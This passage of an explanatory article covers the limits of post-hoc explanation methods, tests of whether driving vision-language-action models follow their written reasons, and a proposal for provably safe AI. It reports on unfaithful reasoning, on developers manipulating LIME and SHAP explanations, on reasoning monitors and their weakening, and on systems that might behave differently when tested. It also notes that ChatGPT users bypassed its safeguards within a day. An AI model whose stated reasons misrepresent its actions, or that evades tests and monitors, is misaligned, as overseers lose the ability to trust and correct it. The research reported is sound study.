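where A₁, A₂ and so on are the values of the grids there. Suppose there are two grids with weights 0.5 and −0.3. A position with the values 2 and 0 gets a heat of 1.0. One with the values 1 and 3 gets 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which the formula turns into zero. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. It is also blurry. A 7 × 7 grid divides an image 224 pixels wide into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, and one such square could contain both rib and lung.

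Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, need no access to the inside of the network. They hide parts of the input and record what happens to the output. Suppose an engineer does this with an X-ray and gets the following probabilities of pneumonia from the model:

| Visible parts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither bones nor lungs | 0.2 |
| Bones only | 0.5 |
| Lungs only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple formula to such results:

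probability ≈ w₀ + w₁ · (bones visible) + w₂ · (lungs visible),

where each bracket is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Copies that resemble the original image count for more in the fit. If each hidden part halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives the bones a credit of 0.5 and the lungs 0.3. If all four copies count equally, the credits are 0.45 and 0.25. The user has to choose the weighting.

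Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. They average what each part adds over every order in which the parts could appear. If the bones appear first, they raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If they appear after the lungs, they raise it from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. Their credit is the average, 0.45. The lungs add 0.1 or 0.4, so their credit is 0.25. Together the credits make 0.7, exactly the difference between the full image and the empty one. For n parts, the credit of part i is

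φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ s(S and i) − s(S) ],

where s is the model's score and the sum covers every set S of the other parts. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so the SHAP software usually estimates the values.

A third option is to hide one part of the full image at a time. This gives the bones 0.6 and the lungs 0.4, which add up to more than the total rise of 0.7. All these credits follow correctly from the same four probabilities. They differ because 0.3 of the rise occurs only when both parts are visible, and no calculation can establish which part should get the credit for it. The results also depend on what replaces a hidden part. Covering the ribs with a grey patch creates an image unlike any in the training data, and the network's response to it may have little bearing on real patients.

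### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a hospital database stores the same measurement in two columns, x₁ and x₂, so that the values are always equal. Three models could use them in different ways. For a patient with the value 1, compared with a reference value of 0, the results are:

| Model | Prediction | Credits for x₁ and x₂ | Prediction if someone changes only x₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
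| x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The three models make identical predictions for every patient in the database, so accuracy tests cannot tell them apart. Each set of credits correctly describes its own model. The difference matters to an engineer, because a fault in the second column would ruin one model and not affect another. But a researcher who took the credits as evidence about the disease would draw a different conclusion about it from each model. Neighbouring pixels in a medical image are often nearly equal, so heat maps have a milder form of the same problem.

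Even for one model, the credits depend on how the method hides a column. In the model that uses only x₁, x₂ gets no credit if hiding x₁ means setting it to 0. But some versions of the method fill the gap with a value predicted from the other columns. They would restore x₁ from x₂, so either column alone would be enough to predict 1. The Shapley values would then be (0.5, 0.5), which gives half the credit to a column the model never uses.

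Oh and Jin (2026) make the general argument in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A test of accuracy compares a model's predictions with what happens in the world, and a test of faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither compares how the model works with how the world works, so better scores on both cannot supply that comparison. In the two-column example, accuracy and faithfulness are already perfect, but which column matters is still unknown.

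### Random weights, misleading models and an impossibility theorem

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check on heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change completely. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but some other methods produced much the same picture, probably because they mostly traced the edges in the image. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. In 2022, Adebayo and different colleagues found that explanations may fail to reveal a misleading pattern in the training data if the user doesn't already suspect it. The clinicians whom Jabbour and colleagues tested were in a similar position.

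Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. They built models that discriminated by attributes such as race, while the explanations attributed the models' decisions to harmless inputs. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer therefore needs other evidence. The problem matters in lending as well as medicine, because US lenders must give the main reasons when they refuse someone credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites later work warning that the ambiguity of these methods lets a company choose explanations that are hard to contest.

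Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that explanation methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP, can be no better than random guessing for working out how a prediction would respond to a change in an input. A method is complete if the credits it gives the inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference, such as the average prediction. It is linear if the credits for a sum of two models equal the sums of the credits for each. The theorem requires the models to come from a sufficiently varied class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

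A model with one input, such as a blood test, shows how this can happen. Suppose two such models both give a patient a risk of 0.8, and both have an average risk of 0.5. Completeness then requires the blood test to get a credit of 0.3 in both. But near this patient's result, the risk may rise with the blood value in one model and fall with it in the other. A doctor can't tell from the credit whether the risk rises or falls, but could find out by running the model twice more with slightly different values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question needs an answer, then querying the model directly.

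### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers often test a heat map by hiding what it highlights, but the result depends on which part they hide. Suppose a photograph shows a mole surrounded by ordinary skin, and a skin-cancer model gives the photograph a score of 0.9 for melanoma. One explanation attributes the score to the centre of the mole, and another attributes it to the edge.

| Explanation | Score with only this part visible | Drop from 0.9 | Score with only this part hidden | Drop from 0.9 |
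|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Edge | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when only the named part of the image is visible. A small drop is good because it means that the part can almost support the prediction alone, and the centre scores better on this measure. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the named part is removed. Here a large drop is good because it means that the prediction depends on that part, and the edge scores better. Both measurements can be correct, since the edge may matter mainly in contrast with the surrounding skin, and that contrast disappears when only the edge is visible.

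A third measure, infidelity, makes many small changes to the input and averages the squared difference between the score change that the credits predict and the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle what an explanation claims, which changes to the input would test that claim or how to combine the results. The explanation's purpose can settle some of these choices. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same without the edge of the mole needs comprehensiveness. For lenders' notices, though, Shanklin and colleagues found that even the legal purpose settles only some of the choices. A supplier's claim that its heat maps are "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also names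 the measure.

### A theorem about complete explanations

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a limit that is not specific to particular methods. Four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can understand and complete faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful in their sense if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. They leave "understandable" undefined and assume only that such an explanation must be reasonably short.

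The proof treats an explanation as part of a description of the correct answer. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method can then specify an answer with probability Q in about −log₂ Q bits. A good model gives correct answers high probabilities, so this code is short. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct the answer. They therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the answer from the input, whose length is known as the Kolmogorov complexity. On average, and leaving out small terms,

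length of code + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct answer.

Suppose describing a generated picture takes at least a million bits, even for someone who has the prompt, and using the model's probabilities shortens the description to 200,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation must then contain about 800,000 bits. At seven bits per character, that is around 114,000 characters for one picture, the length of a short book.

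The theorem is much less restrictive for a single diagnosis. A yes-or-no answer takes about one bit to describe, plus a fixed overhead, so the inequality allows a very short explanation. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "the probability of melanoma is 0.83" is a completely faithful explanation of the model's output for one photograph, although it gives no reason for that output. They note that the theorem can also cover a model's internal values, if these count as part of the output. An explanation of the whole classifier might still need to be long, because it would have to account for the answers to millions of photographs.

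Suzuki and Wang acknowledge other limits. Nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment, so the claim that language and images are complex enough remains a reasonable hypothesis. The theorem also ignores computation time and covers only complete faithfulness, so it sets no limit on explanations that are 95% faithful. They conclude that rules for AI should assume that explanations are always incomplete, which is sensible for large generative models. But an incomplete explanation can still be exactly true, such as the statement that hiding the bones lowers the X-ray model's probability of pneumonia from 0.9 to 0.3.

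### Readable models or approximate explanations

Rudin had used a simpler argument for readable models. An explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. Any explanation that differs from the model must be wrong in some cases, and a doctor usually can't tell whether the present patient is one of them. She also objects that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. A map centred on a mole would look the same whether the model had found signs of cancer or signs that the mole was harmless.

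Her alternative works best on data with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure, where she argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. Images are harder because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Chanda and colleagues partly solved this by training the dermatologists' model to recognise features that doctors use. It reached 86.5% accuracy on images from its own sources, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network, and 76.9% on images from elsewhere, compared with 77.1%. Building in the explanations caused little or no loss of accuracy in this case, but dermatologists first had to annotate the training images.

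Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that such explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that an approximation can still be useful, as simplified models are throughout science. Human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. The paper cites an experiment in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those with predictions alone, and experts became better at rejecting wrong predictions.

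This is evidence against the view that post-hoc explanations can never help. But the results of Jabbour and colleagues and the larger trials in the 2026 review suggest that doctors shouldn't expect the same benefit elsewhere. The comparison with human experts also has a weakness, because a hospital can judge an expert by a long record of decisions as well as by the reasons given. Hatherley and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want hospitals to combine explanations with information about a system's reliability, training data, design and known failures. They don't regard explanations as a complete solution to model opacity. Rudin's objection remains strongest where a doctor has to decide from the heat map alone whether to believe a prediction about one patient.

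### Explanations as hypotheses to test

An engineer who is developing or checking a model can use a heat map differently, because there is time to test what it suggests. If the map for an elderly patient highlights the ribs, the model may be using bone density as a sign of age. To test this, the engineer can edit the bones in many X-rays, leave the lungs unchanged and measure how the predictions change. The engineer can also compare the model's errors by age group, without editing any images, to see whether it overestimates pneumonia in everyone aged 80 or over. This comparison could have exposed the biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' study without a heat map, but someone has to think of checking age, and a heat map can prompt them to do so.

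Researchers can use explanations of accurate models in the same way to get ideas about a disease. Oh and Jin argue that an explanation can at most suggest how something could work, not how it actually works. Suppose a faithful heat map shows that an accurate model uses a faint pattern near the edge of a tumour. The pattern might be part of the disease, or it might come from the scanner that a specialist hospital uses for its sickest patients. To find out which, researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as scans of the same patients on different machines or tissue samples from the tumour's edge.

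Software can do some of the testing when the question is only about the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts an explanation of another AI and breaks it into separate claims. Suppose one claim is that a game-playing policy made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. The system removes the iron from the game and runs the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, the system deletes or rewrites the claim.

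Kim and colleagues tried this on 41 questions about three game-playing policies. To score an explanation, they used it to predict what the policy would do in altered situations, then ran the policy to check. Explanations that had gone through the tests gave correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best existing method. When the language model reconsidered its draft without running any tests, 18% of the predictions were correct. An untested explanation from a language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, although only 14% of its predictions were correct. These experiments involved games, where software can remove the iron and leave everything else unchanged. Removing signs of age from an X-ray without disturbing the signs of disease is much harder.

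## A driving model that states its reasons before it acts

Heat maps are made after a model has decided, but some newer driving models write a reason first and then plan the car's movement. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, which might write "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" and then produce a path for the next six seconds. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, 2026) tests whether the path depends on the sentence by changing the sentence and measuring how far the path moves.

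### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action model, a language model extended to take in images and output movements. It receives about two seconds of camera images and the car's recent motion. Cosmos-Reason, a language model that NVIDIA trained to answer questions about physical scenes, first writes a short reason for the driving decision. A second network, the action expert, then refines random numbers into a path in a few steps.

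The action expert can use everything the language model has processed, including the images, the car's motion and the reason. The reason can therefore influence the path, but nothing guarantees that it will. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some other driving models the path doesn't depend on the text at all, because they produce both from the same visual information.

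The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 milliseconds to generate the reason. At 20 m/s, the car travels 1.4 m in those 70 milliseconds.

To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA added written reasons to 700,000 video segments. An annotator, either a person or a large model such as GPT-5, looked at the two seconds before a decision and noted what might have influenced the decision, such as a red light. The annotator then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, chose the decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to its cause. To keep out hindsight, the sentence could not cite anything that happened after the decision.

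Observers wrote the training sentences after the event, inferring the drivers' reasons without asking them. A network could learn to write such sentences and to drive like these drivers without connecting the two.

### Equations that keep the path drivable

The action expert doesn't output positions. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. Fixed equations then update the car's speed v, heading θ and position (x, y) over each time step Δt:

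v′ = v + a·Δt

θ′ = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)

y′ = y + ½·Δt·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s along the x-axis and the network outputs an acceleration of −2 m/s² and a curvature of 0.02 per metre, a turn with a 50 m radius. After a tenth of a second, the speed is 9.8 m/s and the heading has changed by about 1.1 degrees. The car has moved 0.99 m forward and 1 cm sideways. The next acceleration and curvature apply from this new position, heading and speed.

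Whatever numbers the network produces, the equations only allow the car to move in the direction it is pointing, so the path can't slide sideways or jump between lanes. Engineers call such a path kinematically feasible. This hard constraint needs no separate check.

The equations don't account for forces, however. At 20 m/s, a turn of 10 m radius requires a sideways acceleration of v²κ = 40 m/s², about four times gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide. The equations would still produce a smooth curve from those numbers. NVIDIA reports that 97.4% of the model's paths stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44.1% for a version that generated paths piece by piece like text. This is a large improvement in typical behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee that any single path will stay within that range.

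The equations do not include other road users either, so they accept a smooth path through a pedestrian. Waymo's validation layer is meant to reject such paths, whereas NVIDIA's documentation for its released model, *Alpamayo 1*, warns that the model lacks the redundant safety mechanisms a complete driving system needs. The equations would also accept a path that speeds up after the model has written that it will stop.

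### Rewarding agreement

After learning from the recorded examples, the model sometimes contradicted itself. It would write that the car should stop at a sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for the same scene, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

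Part of the score comes from a large language model, which grades the written reason from 0 to 5 against a reference sentence. Another part rewards paths that stay close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky movement. The rest rewards consistency between the reason and the path. A program translates the path into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the written reason. The answer earns 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or the program can't interpret the reason.

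| Training | Average distance from the human driver's path | Grade for the reason | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for the reason | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + rewards for the reason and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + rewards for the reason, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

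NVIDIA's reported 37% gain in consistency is a rise from 0.62 to 0.85. It comes from a version with half a billion parameters, a twentieth the size of the model NVIDIA later released. The paper describes only one scoring method, the same matching program that supplied the reward, so the gain shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. A separate measure of agreement might have risen less.

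When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasons, their grade rose by 45%, but their consistency with the car's behaviour fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Consistency can improve because the path changes to fit the sentence, or because the sentence changes to fit a path that the images had already determined. The score is the same in both cases. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show formally that agreement is necessary for faithfulness, given a perfect judge of agreement, but not sufficient, because a model can write a fully consistent account and still compute its path without using the text. Their stricter definition requires an experiment in which someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right". The car must then turn right, and the images must have no way to restore the original path. One of the paper's senior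 authors, Marco Pavone, also works at NVIDIA and helped develop Alpamayo-R1.

### Does writing a reason improve the driving?

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with the same network trained to produce paths without reasons. Each model predicted six paths per scene, and the error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. Producing reasons reduced this error from 0.834 to 0.794 m in the main test set and from 0.994 to 0.868 m in difficult scenes. NVIDIA reports the reduction in difficult scenes as 12%.

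In AlpaSim, a simulator that NVIDIA builds from recorded drives, the models then drove through 75 difficult scenarios. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA describes as a 25% reduction, but this is a difference of about one scenario. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, the distance hardly changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 km. The model also drove a test car through city traffic without human intervention.

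These gains are clearest in difficult scenes and in keeping the car on the road, but they don't establish that the car acts on its stated reasons. Learning to write about construction barriers may make a network better at noticing them, which would improve its path even if it never used what it wrote. Foutter and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where an annotator judged the reason to be unchanged or worse.

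A model does not need to be as large as Alpamayo to score well in the simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Alpamayo, outperformed both Alpamayo 1 (the later name of Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5.

### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues tested Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5 and two models from other groups, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes its path as a continuation of its reasoning text. ORION passes an internal summary from its language model to a separate planner. The tests used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, two public collections of recorded drives.

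For each scene, the researchers let a model write its reason, then changed the text and had the model compute the path again from the same images. They made five kinds of change:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with the same amount of meaningless filler
- swapping in the decision from a different scene
- rewriting the decision so that it was wrong, for example "nudge left" instead of "nudge right"
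- negating the decision with a fixed template, for example by saying that the way is clear and there is no need to stop

Any change of wording might move the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect = movement after the edit − movement after the paraphrase.

Movement here means the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For example, if an edit moves the path by 0.9 m, a paraphrase by 0.3 m and blanking the cameras by 3 m, the effect of the edit is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 m, or 20% of the effect of blanking.

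The table gives the results as percentages of that effect, calculated from the distances in the paper.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Wrong decision | Negated | Movement with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
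| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted mainly to whether they had any real text. Rewriting ORION's decision to be wrong had no more effect than paraphrasing it. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on both sets of scenes, so an unusual choice of scenes doesn't explain it. Alpamayo-R1 responded to wrong decisions but hardly at all to swapped or negated ones.

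Only Alpamayo-1.5 consistently changed its path when the meaning of its stated reason changed, with effects of 14% to 19%. But deleting the reason moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. The images and the car's motion were apparently enough to determine the path, so the model's own reason added little, although a false reason could shift the path.

### Removing the object the model named

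A reason such as "slow down for the pedestrian" also implies that the pedestrian matters. To test whether the named object matters, Manalu and colleagues erased it from the camera images and reran the model from the start, so that it wrote a new reason and planned a new path.

To erase an object from the images, the researchers used software to locate it in every frame and camera view, and people corrected its outline. Five annotators compared three programs for erasing objects, and the researchers chose the one with the best ratings, which also removes shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which a trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

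The new reasons never referred to the missing object as if it were still there, so the text depended on the images. However, the paths did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the key object erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how often they occur.

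### Saying left and going right

The simplest test needs no editing. The researchers took every scene where the original reason described an upcoming move to the left or right and recorded which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and scenes | Path ended on the stated side | Typical distance between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
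| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

For Alpamayo-1.5, the 95% confidence interval is 38% to 54%, so the stated direction did not predict the side measurably better than chance. ORION's output contained too few stated sideways moves to give a result.

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, although the path depended little on what the text said. This may be because both follow from the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives along with the images. An instruction to turn left, for example, could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path to the left. Rewriting the sentence would then change the path little, because the instruction would still be there.

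Alpamayo-1.5 shows that a sentence can also influence a path without describing it. If a road bends left with a radius of 1 km, a car that stays in its lane is 60²/(2 × 1,000) = 1.8 m to the left of its original line of travel after 60 m. If the sentence shifts the path by half a metre, the car ends up 1.3 m to the left with "nudge right" and 2.3 m to the left with "nudge left". Changing that one word moves the car by a metre, but the car still ends up on the left when the sentence is "nudge right".

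The car's path is already on record after a crash, so an engineer investigating it would want to know why the car took that path. AutoVLA's sentence mostly repeats the path's direction. Its 93% match is therefore weak evidence that the pedestrian or truck it mentions was the real reason.

### Objections to the tests

The example of the bend also shows a weakness in the left-right test. A nudge is a small move within a lane, so "right" means right of the lane's centre. If the test measures left and right from the car's initial heading, a slight bend can hide a correct nudge. NVIDIA's definitions also describe a nudge as temporary, so the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. AutoVLA's announced moves were much larger, so they were easier to score. Measuring the greatest sideways shift relative to the lane would score the Alpamayo models more fairly and might raise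 their scores considerably.

This may help explain why NVIDIA's consistency score of 0.85 is so much higher. NVIDIA compared movements along the whole path, counted speed as well as steering, and included scenes in which the car stayed in its lane. It also tested a different model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Camera blanking is also a severe baseline because it removes almost everything a driving model needs, so an effect 19% as large may still be large. The wrong decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 m on average and by 2.09 m at its end, more than half the width of a typical lane. A weak response can be desirable, since a good model should brake for a pedestrian in the road even if someone replaces its reason with "the path ahead is clear". However, the comparison between kinds of edit doesn't depend on the baseline, and AutoVLA responded more to losing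 its text than to having the meaning changed.

The measured distance also has no direction, so it shows that a false sentence moved Alpamayo-1.5's path, but not that the car did what that sentence said.

Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not gone through the reinforcement learning described in NVIDIA's paper, as NVIDIA's documentation confirms, so that version's results don't test the 37% gain. Alpamayo-1.5 did have reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1.5*, but its path still ended on the stated side in only 46% of scenes. The missing training can't fully explain the mismatch between stated side and path unless the newer model was trained with different rewards.

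Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason that Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to meaning. Manalu and colleagues treat the two Alpamayo models as differing only in this training, but NVIDIA also lists a new underlying language model and support for navigation instructions and flexible numbers of cameras, any of which could have contributed. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* has since introduced Alpamayo 2 Super, which is about three times as large and was not part of the study.

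Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with several accounts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, and the model's path did not change. They tested only one scene, though, and an average effect of 14% to 19% over hundreds of scenes is compatible with no effect in some of them.

Their main experiment tested whether models can identify which objects matter. At a junction, a green light may be the reason a car proceeds. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but would if they stepped out, and a parked car may have no effect at all. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of such questions correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model that Chembu and colleagues treat as Alpamayo's starting point, scored 70.6%. Alpamayo's score may be low partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Across 13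 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with accuracy in predicting the car's path (r = −0.1), so good driving is weak evidence that a model can explain a scene correctly.

### What experiments on language models add

Barez and colleagues argue against treating written reasoning as an explanation. They base this partly on the hint experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, where models often left the hint out of their reasoning.

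Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint points to answer B, and the model works through a calculation that also determines its answer. The model's text leaves out one influence but reports the other correctly. Similarly, "slow down for the pedestrian" could be a true account of why a car braked even if a wet road also contributed. Leaving out the road makes the reason incomplete, which matters to someone studying a crash, but doesn't make it false.

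The KAIST study largely avoids this dispute because it changes the stated reason and measures the result, rather than relying on what the models failed to mention. This is the most direct test of Barez and colleagues' condition that changing a step should change the conclusion. AutoVLA and ORION mostly fail the test, and Alpamayo-1.5 partly passes it. A drawback of such edits is that they force a model to continue from text it would not have written.

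*RFEval* (2026) applied similar edits to the reasoning of language models. Most failures occurred because the reasoning and the answer disagreed, rather than because the edits had no effect. Alpamayo-1.5 is similar in that its stated reasons influence its actions but can also disagree with them. *RFEval* also found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that a correct answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning.

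Foutter and colleagues tried to train for more than agreement between the final decision and the path. Their critic, a second model called Pinocchio, checks five links, including whether the description fits the images and whether the justification follows from the description. Rewarding the driving model when these links held raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% compared with the best existing method for aligning reasons and actions. The more informative test used edited images. A car that changes lanes because of a fallen tree, for example, should drive straight on when the tree is edited out. The new model responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as an existing one.

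A car could also check its reasons against its path while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies this kind of monitor and describes why the two are hard to compare. The reason usually refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the path is a list of coordinates. The left-right test has the same difficulty. Developers already use written reasoning to monitor AI agents outside driving, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Even a monitor that judged every match correctly would test only whether the reason and the path agree, not whether the reason influenced the path. Judging by the left-right results, it would have flagged about half of Alpamayo-1.5's announced moves and fewer than a tenth of AutoVLA's on DriveLM, although AutoVLA's path depended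 less on the meaning of its text.

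## The proposal to prove general AI systems safe against a model of the world

The checks on aircraft, cars and robots each cover one kind of machine and a few physical quantities. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people. Before such a system acted, a verifier would have to use a mathematical model of the world to prove that the action met an agreed safety standard. The system would not need to give reasons, so the proof would not depend on whether stated reasons, like those the driving models give, had influenced its actions.

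The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a powerful system. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They compare this with early civil engineering, when about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

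### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The world model describes what could happen after each action. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable and how much risk people will tolerate. The verifier produces a certificate, which gives others checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system with all three "guaranteed safe", although the guarantee may be only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

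Without a world model, a proof can cover only a system's inputs and outputs. The 2017 proofs about ACAS Xu, for example, covered the networks' advisories but not where the aircraft would end up.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: a learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested against models that people made; 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws; 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
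| Specification | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: handwritten formal rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic with some terms defined by neural networks; 5: AI-written parts that people have audited | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests, from improvised to partly randomised | 4–5: automated searches for failures; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a finite search with a known limit on what it has missed; 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

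A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people can inspect the program that checks the proof instead of the proof itself, and that program may be only a few hundred lines long. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors precisely and the people around it more loosely.

A simulator that predicts well may still be a poor basis for proving safety. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can retain all the information needed to predict rewards while losing a variable that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones.

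### Why the network can remain a black box

The verifier judges an action by its predicted consequences, so nobody has to know how the network chose it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this approach may be much easier than making the network understandable, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well. They accept that making the network understandable could be easier in some fields, and that only experience will settle the question.

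The proposal still needs explanations that people can follow, but of the world model and the specification instead of the network. An error in either the model or the specification can make a valid proof worthless. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan for a UK research programme, Ammann expects human review to concentrate on these assumptions as AI does more of the proving.

### One action on a power grid

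Suppose an AI system schedules power stations on a grid that runs at 50 Hz. The wind is strong, so the system proposes switching off a gas plant for half an hour. The specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.5 Hz if any one station fails during that time.

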